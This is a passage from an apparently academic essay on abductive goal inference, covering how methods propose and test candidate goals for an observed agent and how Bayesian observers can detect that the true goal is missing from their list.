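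Tomis Kapitan, who wrote a series of papers on Peirce in the 1990s, went further. His abstract in The Commens Encyclopedia (2000) separates selecting a hypothesis for further study from generating it. He says that selection is practical reasoning, which is deductively valid when done correctly, and that generation "is not inferential at all". Shaffer (2022), in *Integrating Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation*, describes Kapitan's attempts to write Peirce's abduction out as an argument. The most promising version adds the premise that the hypothesis A is more economical than the rivals anyone has thought of, and concludes that someone who wants an explanation of the fact C should look into A. This is sensible advice, but it applies only to hypotheses someone has already thought of.

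Norwood Russell Hanson defended the opposite view. His book *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) presents Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses as an abductive inference. He later argued that scientists can have reasons to expect a certain kind of hypothesis before they have thought of a specific one. The blue lamp example shows how this could work. The agent follows a lamp that the observer has not recorded, so it seems indifferent between the two branches. Suppose the observer replays each level and the agent nearly always repeats its earlier choice. An indifferent agent would not do that, so something in the level must be guiding it. The observer has not thought of a lamp, but has a good reason to look for an unrecorded difference between the branches.

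Gerhard Schurz and Jaakko Hintikka both describe abduction as a search strategy. Schurz says its main function is to lead people to a promising conjecture in a reasonable time. Hintikka denied that it is inference at all. Shaffer agrees that the search as a whole is not an inference but thinks it contains several. The inference made in discovery concludes only that a hypothesis might be true, and later ones conclude that it is worth pursuing or likely to be true. Paavola (2004), in *Abduction through Grammar, Critic, and Methodeutic*, argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to whether a single abductive step is valid. Because abduction is a weak form of inference, he thinks we should also judge it by its role in the whole process of inquiry.

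Yu and Zenker, who count only generation as abduction, propose testing an abductive argument by asking whether abduction suits the situation, whether the observation is reliable and complete, whether it follows from hypothesis A, and whether A is testable and plausible. None of these questions involves comparing A with a rival. They also point out that people can conjecture a hypothesis without evaluating it but can't evaluate one that nobody has conjectured, which is a good reason to keep the two tasks separate. But their argument scheme keeps Peirce's second step, so Frankfurt's objection applies to it too.

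Frankfurt seems to be right about the schema, but one way of generating hypotheses can still be better than another, even if no single guess is justified. When a computer program proposes goals, researchers can measure how often it proposes the true one and how much computation it needs, whether or not they call the proposals inferences.

### What a generative method has to add

An evaluative method takes a list of goals and some behaviour and returns a ranking. To generate goals as well, it needs six further things:

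1. A signal that the list needs new candidates. The posterior can't provide one, because the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1 however badly they all fit. Checks on how well the best candidate predicts behaviour are one possibility.
2. A source of candidates, such as a dictionary, a programming language or a language model.
3. A limit on which candidates to consider, since a rich source supplies far more than anyone can score.
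4. A rule for giving a new candidate a probability.
5. A test on fresh data, because a goal that someone devised to fit certain behaviour will naturally fit that behaviour.
6. A rule for stopping.

Bayes' theorem doesn't supply the fourth item, because it only revises the probabilities of hypotheses already on the list. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called reverse Bayesianism, under which thinking of a new possibility must not change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose an observer gives "seeks the coin" two thirds of the probability and "seeks the exit" one third, then thinks of the lamp and gives it 10 per cent. The coin now gets 60 per cent and the exit 30, so the coin is still twice as probable.

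The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016) take the new candidate's share from a catch-all hypothesis, which says that none of the listed candidates is true. If the coin has 60 per cent, the exit 30 and the catch-all 10, the lamp might get 4 points from the catch-all, leaving 6. This also preserves the ratio between the coin and the exit. But "none of the above" makes no definite prediction, so the observer can't calculate how well it explains the behaviour. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore represent the catch-all by a set of probability assignments. Neither rule determines how large a share the new candidate should get.

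The observer must also account for behaviour from before the new candidate joined the list. One way is to assign the lamp goal the probability it should have had at the outset, then apply Bayes' theorem to all the recorded choices. Suppose the agent followed the lamp in all 50 levels. When β = 2, each choice has a probability of 0.88 under the lamp goal and 0.5 under indifference. Each choice therefore multiplies the odds of the lamp goal against indifference by 1.76, and 50 choices multiply them by about 2 trillion. With this much evidence, the starting probability hardly matters. Even if the lamp goal began a million times less probable than indifference, it would end up about 2 million times more probable.

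### Proposing goals and filtering them

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that models how people generate and rank guesses about an agent's goal. The paper tests it on a game called Block Words, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells a word, and an observer guesses the word as the agent builds. To score one candidate word, the algorithm must simulate how an agent with that goal would plan, so the computation needed to score every word grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

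The algorithm avoids this cost by keeping at most N hypotheses at a time. After each move it takes five steps:

1. It proposes N new words by completing partial words. It usually starts with the tower that the agent has just added to, and uses statistics about which letters tend to follow one another in English.
2. For each new word, it simulates the agent's planning from the first move onwards and calculates how probable the observed moves would be if that word were the goal.
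3. It gives the new word a weight equal to its prior probability times the probability of the moves, divided by the probability of proposing that word.
4. It multiplies the weight of each word it already held by the probability of the latest move.
5. It randomly draws N words from the whole collection, favouring those with high weights, and merges duplicates.

The division in the third step keeps a proposal's frequency from counting as evidence for it. If one word is proposed ten times as often as another based on letter statistics, each copy of the first gets a tenth of the weight of each copy of the second, other things being equal.

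For example, if the agent has put an "i" on top of "nk", the algorithm may propose "pink". The agent then puts a "t" on top of the "p". "Pink" is still a likely word according to the letter statistics, but an agent that wanted to spell it would be unlikely to cover the "p" with another block. The word therefore loses most of its weight, and the algorithm soon drops it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people and showed each of them 8 of 16 animated scenarios. They told participants only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. When the animation paused, participants could type in new guesses and delete old ones. A correct guess earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses, so listing every possibility didn't pay. The researchers excluded 175 of the 800 sets of responses because the participants never revised their guesses or never removed any.

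They compared the remaining responses with the full algorithm and two alternatives. The first alternative was exact Bayesian inference over every dictionary word that the blocks could spell (145 to 807 words per scenario). The second used the proposals alone, without simulating the agent's planning. They measured similarity as the overlap between two distributions of guesses, as a fraction of everything that either distribution covers, so 1 means the distributions are identical and 0 means they have no words in common.

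The full algorithm's overlap with human guesses was 0.33 to 0.36, depending on N. Exact inference reached 0.31, and the proposals alone reached 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are small, especially since the researchers had tuned the models' settings to match the same participants. Two random halves of the participants had an overlap of 0.44, so even the best model missed part of the pattern in people's guesses.

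Individual scenarios show more clearly what each part of the algorithm contributes. In one, the agent put an "m" on an "f", which made "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". The guesses of participants and of both models that simulate planning reflected this, but the proposals alone did not. In another, the opening moves misleadingly suggested "atom" and "custom". Participants kept these guesses for too long, and so did the full algorithm with N = 2, the setting that matched people best.

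Filtering can also compensate for a poor source of candidates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried a cruder source that completes a randomly chosen tower, favouring towers that look like parts of words. With 50 hypotheses, the proposals alone gave the true word an average probability of 0.070. Adding the planning simulation raised this to 0.160, though filtering can't help if the source never proposes the true word.

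The algorithm also doesn't need a signal that the list is incomplete, because it proposes new words after every move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that people are more selective about when they look for new hypotheses.

### Reward functions written as code

In the Alignment Auditor, a reward function was a weighted sum of features the researchers had fixed beforehand. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead writes the reward function as a short Python program that takes a description of the current state and returns a number.

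The language model begins with examples of expert behaviour and writes several programs meant to give high numbers to the expert's states and low numbers to states that a random policy visits. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies candidates and keeps the best, then improves the programs. To score a program *r*, the researchers calculate

D(*s*) = exp(*r*(*s*)) / [exp(*r*(*s*)) + π(*a* | *s*)]

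for each state *s*, where π(*a* | *s*) is the policy's probability of the action taken there. The program's fitness is the average of log D(*s*) over the expert's states plus the average of log(1 − D(*s*)) over the others. It therefore rises when the program rewards the expert's states and not the others.

In each round, the search picks programs at random, favouring fitter ones, and the language model rewrites them. The prompt includes states that the program scored wrongly and the scores it gave them. When the data need extending, the researchers train a new agent on the best program and add its behaviour to the negative examples. This can expose mistakes, such as a reward that the agent can earn without doing what the expert did.

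Sapora and colleagues tested the method on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a collection of simulated mazes in which an agent fetches objects and opens doors. Using eight expert runs per task, the search found programs that ranked all the expert's final states above the negative states, even in runs that the search had not used. The researchers then trained new agents on the inferred rewards and, for comparison, trained others on the true reward and others with GAIL, an imitation method in which a neural network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. GAIL had 2,000 expert runs per task.

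| Task | Success rate with true reward | With GRACE reward | With GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Many tasks at once | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The matching-door task shows that a program can rank held-out examples correctly and still be a poor reward for training. It may give the agent too little guidance along the way or reward something slightly different from the true goal. When training goes badly, Sapora and colleagues ask the language model to revise the program so that the reward rises steadily during expert runs. Such revisions can make training much easier, but a reward's usefulness in training is no evidence that the expert had that reward.

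They also used the method on simulated walking robots, where it needed about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. An agent trained on the inferred reward for a humanoid robot scored 5,809 points, compared with 6,455 for one trained on the true reward and 6,521 for GAIL with 200 expert runs. The researchers suspect that the language model had trouble with the long lists of numbers describing the robot's body.

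Another test used recordings of people operating the clock app on an Android phone, for example to set a timer. The negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator. A program that only detected the clock app could therefore tell many of the examples apart without representing what the person wanted to do. More informative negative examples would show people using the clock app for a different purpose.

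### Goals proposed during a conversation

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, let an assistant add goals to its list during a conversation. They represent goals as ordinary phrases, such as "I want cocoa". To calculate how well a goal explains what the user said, they have a language model role-play someone with that goal and measure the probability it assigns to the user's words.

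The list also includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model plays a person without being told what the person wants. Suppose the other goals are cocoa and noodles, and the user asks for something refreshing. If that request is more probable for a person with no stated goal than for someone who wants cocoa or noodles, the Unspecified Goal ranks highest. The language model then proposes new goals, and the method recalculates the probabilities.

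This is a practical way to give the catch-all hypothesis a definite prediction. But the Unspecified Goal represents an ordinary speaker, not every goal missing from the list, so it can fail to reveal that one is missing. If a user with a gluten allergy asks for a chocolate cake, "wants a chocolate cake" will probably explain the request better than the Unspecified Goal does. The assistant then has no reason to look for another goal until the user mentions the allergy.

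Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on multiple-choice questions with five answers, each rephrased four times, which gave 20 candidate goals. Their smaller language model, with eight billion parameters, picked a version of the correct answer 94.4 per cent of the time. Adding the Unspecified Goal as a candidate reduced this to 93.2 per cent, so it rarely interferes when the right answer is present. They did not measure how often the model picks the Unspecified Goal when the right answer is missing, which would test the signal better.

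They then tested the complete system with simulated users on ten shopping tasks and five household robot tasks. Human raters judged how well the final shopping basket, or the robot's actions, suited what the user wanted. The system did better than a version that asked a language model to name the most likely goal without calculating probabilities. But its ratings were not significantly better than those of a version that kept no list of goals and acted directly on the conversation. An explicit list may still help people understand why an assistant acted as it did, but these ratings did not measure that.

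### New candidates or a larger fixed set

A language model can also write the list of candidate goals before the ranking begins. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, give a language model a description of a scene, such as a maze with keys, doors and gems. The model writes a program specifying the objects, the possible actions and the agent's possible goals. An ordinary Bayesian calculation, with equal prior probabilities, then ranks those goals. The results matched human judgements better than direct answers from several language models did. But the set of goals is fixed once the program runs, and the researchers accept the first program that runs to completion.

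The four methods differ in what they can express and when they propose goals.

| Study | Goals the method can express | When it proposes them | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | English words the blocks can spell | After every move | At the end of the scenario |
| Sapora and colleagues | Python functions of the recorded state | At the start and in every round of the search | After a set number of rounds |
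| Ma and colleagues | Short phrases in English | When the Unspecified Goal wins | When the user is satisfied, or after 20 exchanges |
| Ying and colleagues | Goals in a formal planning language | Once, before the ranking | When a program runs to completion |

All these methods could be said to search a fixed set one piece at a time. This is plainly true of Block Words, since exact inference scored every word in the dictionary. The proposals saved computation there but could not produce a goal outside the dictionary.

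In a sense, GRACE also chooses from a fixed set of candidates, because the rules of Python determine in advance which programs are possible. But there are about 10¹⁹⁸ strings of 100 ordinary keyboard characters, and although most are not valid programs, far too many are valid for any computer to score them all. By the same standard, anyone who proposes a new theory in English is only selecting a sentence that the language already allowed, so if that ruled out creativity, no scientist would ever have made a creative abduction.

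The useful distinction is therefore between goals a method can express and goals somebody has listed. GRACE and the dialogue method can find goals that nobody listed. In BabyAI, for example, the state is a grid of numbers encoding objects, colours and details such as whether a door is locked. The language model wrote functions that find the agent's position or summarise a set of goals, and later programs reused them. Nobody had supplied these functions as features, so they are modest examples of creative abduction.

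None of these methods can find a goal it can't express. In BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues showed the language model an image of the maze as well as the grid of numbers, but the reward program could read only the grid. If a blue lamp appeared in the image but not in the grid, the language model might guess that the lamp mattered but couldn't write a program that rewarded the agent for reaching it. To find such a goal, a method would have to revise its description of the state during the inference.

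The source of the proposals also restricts the search. Proposals based on letter statistics tend to be common words, and a language model probably tends to propose goals that people often write about. This helps when the aim is to understand a shopper, but a trained system may have learned a goal that few people would think to describe. A language model could be able to express such a goal but be so unlikely to propose it that the search never reaches it. The same restriction may apply when researchers use language models to audit other language models.

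### How often an irrelevant feature fits by chance

The more goals a method can propose, the more likely one of them will fit by accident. Suppose the forked levels differ in 1,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the left branch has a blue lamp or a cracked tile. Assume that none of these features affects the agent, and that each is equally likely to point to either branch, independently of the others and of the agent's choice.

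The probability that a given feature matches all of the agent's first ten choices is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Among 1,000 features, we should expect about one perfect match, and the chance of at least one is about 62 per cent. An observer who searches the features after ten levels will probably find a rule that fits every choice by chance. After 50 levels, the expected number of perfect matches is 1,000 × (1/2)⁵⁰, or about one in a trillion, so a perfect match is very unlikely to be an accident.

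Allowing for mistakes makes accidental matches more common. About 11 of the 1,000 features would match at least nine of the first ten choices. But with 50 levels, the chance that at least one of the features matches 40 or more is only about 1 per cent.

Allowing more complicated goals also increases the number of candidates. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and each pair gives a possible rule in which the agent goes left only when the two features agree. About 490 of these rules would match ten choices by chance, but the expected number that would match 50 is less than one billionth. Each time the number of candidates doubles, one more binary choice is needed to keep the expected number of accidental matches the same.

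A Bayesian observer can allow for the search by dividing the prior probability among the candidates. Suppose indifference starts with the same probability as all 1,000 features combined, so each feature starts with a thousandth of the probability of indifference. Ten choices that all match the lamp multiply the lamp's odds against indifference by about 290, but indifference is still more than three times as probable. After 50 matching choices, the lamp is about 2 billion times as probable as indifference. An observer who first thinks of the lamp after ten levels and gives it the same prior as indifference would already be almost certain that the lamp is the goal.

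Dividing the prior fairly is hard when a person or a language model proposes the goals, because nobody knows how many other goals they would have proposed if the choices had been different. Testing the proposal on fresh data avoids this problem. If the observer picks the lamp after ten levels and then records ten more, an accidental match has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting all ten new levels, however many features the observer considered at first. But the new levels stop being fresh once the observer uses them to choose another goal. Someone who keeps replacing failed proposals and testing the replacements on the same ten levels will eventually find one that passes by chance.

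GRACE passes this kind of test in BabyAI. The search used at most 16 runs per task, and nearly 1,000 others were available for testing. If 2,000 programs labelled 16 runs at random, the chance that at least one labelled them all correctly would be about 3 per cent. The chance that such a program would also label the remaining runs correctly would be negligible.

New data of the same kind still can't distinguish between goals that always coincide, as the coin and the exit did in training. If the blue lamp always casts a glow on the floor, the observer has to build levels in which the lamp and the glow are on different branches.

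## Can the evidence show that the true goal is missing?

The posterior doesn't show whether the true goal is missing from the list, so an observer needs another way to check. Statisticians have studied where the posterior ends up when every candidate is false, and how to test the best candidate without comparing it with a rival.

### Where the posterior goes when every candidate is false

Suppose the agent in the forked levels always takes the more brightly lit branch, but the observer has not recorded the lighting. The brighter branch leads to the coin in 35 of the 50 levels, so the agent goes to the coin 35 times and to the exit 15 times. The observer considers the same two goals as before, but the behavioural model now allows for exits being harder to spot than coins. Under this model, an agent seeking the coin takes the coin's branch 90 per cent of the time, and one seeking the exit takes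 it 20 per cent of the time.

Each trip to the coin multiplies the odds in favour of "seeks the coin" by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Each trip to the exit multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or 1/8. If the two goals start out equally probable, the odds after 50 levels are

4.5³⁵ × (1/8)¹⁵ ≈ 2,000,000,000 to 1

The observer is now all but certain of a goal that the agent does not have.

The coin wins because its predictions are less wrong than the exit's. A standard measure of how wrong they are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the system takes action *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and a candidate gives that action probability *q*(*a*), the divergence is

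D = Σ *p*(*a*) · log[ *p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*) ]

where the sum runs over the possible actions. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. To an observer who ignores the lighting, the agent takes the coin's branch 70 per cent of the time. The divergence is therefore 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15, for the coin, and about 0.58 for the exit. The difference of 0.43 is the average amount by which the logarithm of the odds grows per level. The odds themselves grow by a factor of about 1.5 per level for as long as the observer keeps adding levels of this kind.

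*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that, for independent observations, if the true distribution of the data is outside the set of candidates, the posterior concentrates near the candidate with the smallest divergence from the true distribution. The set may be infinite, but it must not be too complex, and the prior must put enough probability near the closest candidate.

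The closest candidate may still be far from the truth, and which candidate is closest depends on the test levels as well as the agent. If the brighter branch had led to the coin in only 25 of the 50 levels, the same calculation would have favoured the exit by about 1.8 million to 1, even though the agent would have been following the same rule.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior can also end up confined to a set of several candidates without converging on any of them. This can happen in the forked levels under the earlier behavioural model, in which a trip to the coin multiplies the odds by 7.4 and a trip to the exit divides them by 7.4. If each branch is equally likely to be the brighter one, the two goals are equally far from the truth, and the logarithm of the odds wanders up and down at random. After 10,000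 levels, one kind of trip will typically outnumber the other by about 100, which gives odds of about 10⁸⁷ to 1. The observer would be practically certain of one goal at almost any moment, but the favoured goal would keep changing over a long enough series.

Even where one candidate is clearly the closest to the truth, the posterior may not concentrate on it. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that the usual condition on the prior is not enough to guarantee this. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports a failure in an ordinary problem, fitting a curve to points. In the simulation, a fair coin toss determined how each point was generated. On heads, *x* was drawn at random between −1 and 1, and *y* was zero plus some noise. On tails, *x* and *y* were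 both exactly zero. The best curve is therefore a flat line. The candidates were polynomials of various degrees, all of which wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line had a substantial prior probability, yet as the data grew, the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves, which predicted badly.

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, so that the data count for less, and to choose the power with a procedure called SafeBayes. In one of their curve-fitting examples, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4. The same power would reduce the odds in the coin example from 2 billion to about 5,300 to 1. The observer would be less overconfident but would still favour the coin, because the remedy doesn't add candidates. Grünwald and van Ommen also caution that it is unclear how often such failures occur with real data.

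A false assumption can also be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who fits a curve while wrongly assuming normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve. An observer of a trained system can't tell from the posterior whether their own false assumption is harmful or harmless.

### Checking the best candidate on its own

In the coin example, the observer can detect the problem by calculating how often an agent that sought the coin would go to it. Such an agent would go there 45 times out of 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 2.1. The agent went there 35 times, which is 4.7 standard deviations too few. A coin seeker would go there 35 times or fewer in only about one in 13,500 series of 50 levels. "Seeks the exit" fits even worse, since it predicts only 10 trips to the coin. The odds of 2 billion to 1 correctly compare the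 two goals, but neither goal predicts what the agent did.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that checks of this kind are an essential part of Bayesian statistics. They compare the Bayesian calculation to an agent working for a statistician. The calculation assumes that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, while the statistician knows that probably none of them is. The calculation can't correct this by itself, because it gives zero probability to any data that would keep it from converging on the truth, so the statistician has to test the model from outside.

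They recommend posterior predictive checks for this. The statistician draws a candidate from the posterior, simulates a data set from it, and repeats this many times. If some summary of the real data, T, is extreme compared with its values in the simulated data sets, the model fails in that respect. In the coin example, nearly every draw would be "seeks the coin", and T could be the number of trips to the coin.

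Such a check doesn't need a rival hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi point out that by the early twentieth century physicists could tell that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. They also describe a study in which Gelman and a colleague examined how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in American state legislatures. The two began with the usual model, in which redistricting shifts the bias by the same amount everywhere. When they plotted the data, they saw that the model didn't fit, and the plot suggested a better one. Redistricting turned out mainly to reduce bias, whichever party the bias had favoured.

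A failed check is often less helpful than that plot. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a failed check may give little guidance on how to build a better model. The observer can tell from ten missing trips to the coin that something is wrong, but not that the lighting matters.

Failures are also easy to find, because with enough data almost any simplified model will fail. Suppose a model correctly says that an agent seeks the coin, but assumes it errs 10 per cent of the time when the true rate is 11. After 100,000 levels, the number of errors would be more than 10 standard deviations from the model's prediction. Gelman and Shalizi assume that their models are false, and look for errors that would invalidate the particular conclusions they want to draw. A slightly wrong error rate would rarely invalidate a conclusion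 about a system's goal, but a missing goal easily could.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar test. Lazzati and colleagues score a reward by how many fewer points the agent earns under it than an optimal agent would. This score doesn't depend on the other candidates, so every reward on a list can fail. Suppose each candidate gives 1 point for its own destination and 0 for the other, so that an optimal agent would earn 1 point per level. The light-following agent earns 0.7 points per level under the coin reward and 0.3 under the exit reward. The scores are therefore 0.3 and 0.7, and a threshold of 0.2 would reject both rewards. The test can reject every candidate only if the list excludes the all-zero reward, which passes at any threshold.

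### When the noise level hides the missing goal

The check on the count worked because the observer had fixed the error rate at 10 per cent, but observers often estimate the error rate from the same data. For a coin seeker, the best estimate is 30 per cent, which predicts exactly the 35 trips to the coin that were recorded, so the count no longer suggests that the true goal is missing. The recorded choices are also about 2,200 times as probable as they were with the 10 per cent rate.

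There is still a pattern in the errors. If the agent sought the coin and erred at random, the 15 exceptions could fall in any of the 50 levels. They are exactly the 15 levels in which the exit's branch is brighter. There are about 2.25 trillion ways to choose 15 levels out of 50, so random errors would almost never produce this match. But the observer has to sort the levels by brightness to see it, and anyone who thinks to do that has nearly thought of the missing goal already.

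The same limitation applies to predictive checks in general. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) proves that, with enough simulations, a check flags a model if the real value of T lies far out in the tail of the model's predictions. The proof covers only errors that show up in T. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) likewise warns that these checks depend on meaningful summaries and that passing them is not enough to validate an inference. It adds that a check may fail because the posterior is poorly approximated, even if nothing is wrong with the model itself.

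Replaying the levels, as in the blue lamp example, would show that the errors are not random. A coin seeker that errs independently 30 per cent of the time would make the same choice twice in a given level with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent, while the light-following agent would always repeat its choice. But a coin seeker that couldn't see the coin in those 15 levels might also repeat its mistakes, so repeated errors don't prove that the agent has a different goal.

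Replaying the levels doesn't help if the missing goal predicts the same choices as "seeks the coin" in every test. Suppose the agent seeks anything round and yellow, and the coin is the only round, yellow object in the levels. The two goals then give every record of choices the same probability. Any check on these data is therefore as likely to reject "seeks the coin" when it is true as when it is false, so a check with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has only a 5 per cent chance of detecting the missing goal. The narrowing of the posterior that the Alignment Auditor measures doesn't help either. As with the coin and the exit, the observer needs levels where the two goals lead to different choices, such as levels with a grey coin or a yellow ball.

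The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed an error had there been one. Gelman and Shalizi apply this idea to model checking, where passing a check is good evidence for a model only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong. Fifty levels with yellow coins severely test "seeks the coin" against "seeks the exit", but don't test it against "seeks round, yellow things".

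### Treating apparent clumsiness as a warning

An unusually high estimate of the noise in behavior can be a sign that the true goal is missing from the candidates. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to a robot arm that infers what people want from how they move it. If a person's movements look nearly random under every goal on the robot's list, the list is probably inadequate.

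The robot assumes that people prefer paths with a low cost, which is a weighted sum of three features: how efficient the movement is, how far the arm is from the table and how close it comes to a laptop. With θ for the weights and Φ for the features, the probability of a path is

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp( −β · θ·Φ(path) )

As in the noisy model, β measures how reliably the person chooses low-cost paths. The robot infers β together with the weights. Doubling the weights and halving β would leave every probability unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues fixed the length of the weight vector at 1 to make the size of β meaningful. They considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. The robot can raise a flag if the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every combination of weights.

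In a test of this, 12 people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, with different instructions in four scenarios.

| Instruction | Was the goal on the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The correct goal with a high β, for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep away from your body | No | No clear goal, and the lowest values of β |
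| Keep away from your body, from a different starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with a high β, for paths that happened to avoid both |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from a single demonstration, but the correct one from all 12 together |

The first two results are what Bobu and colleagues hoped for. In the third scenario, some demonstrations fitted a listed goal that was false, just as a yellow coin fits "seeks the coin". Other people took paths that ignored the laptop, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, so more varied behaviour helped.

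The fourth scenario shows the opposite error. The formula for closeness to the table adds up the distance along the whole path, so the best path goes straight down to the table and then stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so their motion scored as far from optimal even though their goal was on the robot's list. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing goal from a wrong model of how people act on their goals.

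They also studied corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. If the person used much more effort than that, they were probably trying to change something else. In recordings from 12 more people, the estimated β was significantly higher when the robot's list included the feature they were correcting. The researchers used these recordings to learn which values of β to expect in each case. They could do this only because they had told people what to correct.

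In a further study, 12 people corrected the robot as it worked, once with an estimated β and once with a fixed one. Estimating β brought the robot's final behaviour significantly closer to what the researchers had asked for when the list lacked the relevant feature, but made no significant difference when the list included it. Participants also reported that the robot learned fewer things they hadn't meant to teach it when it estimated β. It did less damage because it gave less weight to corrections it couldn't explain, but it still didn't learn the missing goal.

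The same method would give some warning in the coin example. If the coin is worth 1 and the exit 0, a 10 per cent error rate corresponds to a β of about 2.2, and a 30 per cent error rate to about 0.85. Whether 0.85 is suspiciously low depends on how competent the agent is in other respects. An agent that almost never misses a jump is unlikely to take the wrong branch 30 per cent of the time by accident.

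Researchers can measure a system's competence separately from its goal by watching it on tasks whose reward they know. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes using such tasks to fit a behavioural model, or to learn directly how behaviour maps to rewards. This method is harder to apply to a trained system than to people, because using the training reward to measure the system's competence would assume that it had learned to pursue that reward.

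### Adding "none of the above" to the list

Another approach is to give a probability to the catch-all hypothesis from the start. In a discussion published in 1962 and partly reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), the statistician George Barnard objected to Leonard Savage that the probabilities of the listed hypotheses add up to 1 only if the list is complete, and that nobody can list every hypothesis. In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony addressed this problem by dividing the possibilities into the hypotheses that people have seriously proposed and a catch-all for the rest.

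With a catch-all, ruling out one of two named candidates does not make the other certain. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* models inference by elimination with a catch-all. Suppose the coin goal has a probability of 60 per cent, the exit goal 30 per cent and the catch-all 10 per cent. If new evidence rules out the exit goal and is equally probable under the other two hypotheses, the probability of the coin goal rises to 86 per cent and that of the catch-all to 14 per cent.

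"Equally probable" is hard to apply here because the catch-all makes no definite prediction. The probability of the evidence under the catch-all is an average over all the unlisted goals, weighted by how probable each one is. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought it hopeless to look for this probability in science, because we would have to predict which theories people will invent.

Different stand-ins for the catch-all give very different numbers. If the agent picks a branch at random, the 50 recorded choices are about 35 times as probable as they are for a coin seeker with a 10 per cent error rate. Relative to the same coin seeker, they are about 350 times as probable if the agent takes the coin's branch with some fixed frequency, and every frequency is equally likely in advance, and about 3 × 10¹⁵ times as probable if it follows the light with a 5 per cent error rate.

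With either of the first two stand-ins, the observer would have seen the need to look for another goal, even if nobody had thought of lighting. The "Unspecified Goal" in Ma and colleagues' dialogue method works in much the same way. But if the brighter branch had led to the coin in 45 levels, random choice would have been about 100 million times less probable than "seeks the coin", and the catch-all would have ranked below a false goal.

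Fitelson and Thomason (2008) argue in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* that approximating the catch-all by only its most probable members can fail, because a theory with a tiny prior probability may still account for most of the probability of the evidence. Suppose "follows the light" is at first a million times less probable than "seeks the coin". After the 50 choices, it is about 3 billion times more probable than "seeks the coin", so an observer who left it out of the catch-all would be badly wrong. Gelman and Shalizi cite this argument when they deny that "none of the above" is a small technical fix.

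John Earman also objected in 1992 that each new theory takes its starting probability from the catch-all, so later theories start with less and less, until a new one has little chance. This wouldn't matter much in the forked levels, where 50 choices can overcome a disadvantage of a million to one. But it would matter for a goal that affects choices only in rare situations, because the observer would have few relevant choices to learn from.

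### What would settle the question

Two recent papers address related problems. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) drops the assumption that a learner can reproduce the expert's policy, but still assumes that the true reward is in the reward class. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers records that omit something the decision-maker could see. For example, a doctor's decisions may look poor only because the data lack an observation the doctor had. The paper's method finds the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal.

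This gives the observer another explanation for the 15 exceptions in the coin example. The agent may have an unlisted goal, be careless, or be seeking the coin with different information from what the observer recorded. All three would make "seeks the coin" fit badly, so a method that detects only the bad fit can't distinguish them.

To measure how well a method detects missing goals, researchers could simulate many agents with known goals, remove the true goal and its equivalents from the candidate list for half of the agents, and test whether the method identifies the incomplete lists. They would also have to count false alarms, because a method that labelled every list incomplete would never miss a case. *Calibration, Not Compilation* uses a similar design for statistical models, with faults planted in a catalogue of 20 specifications.

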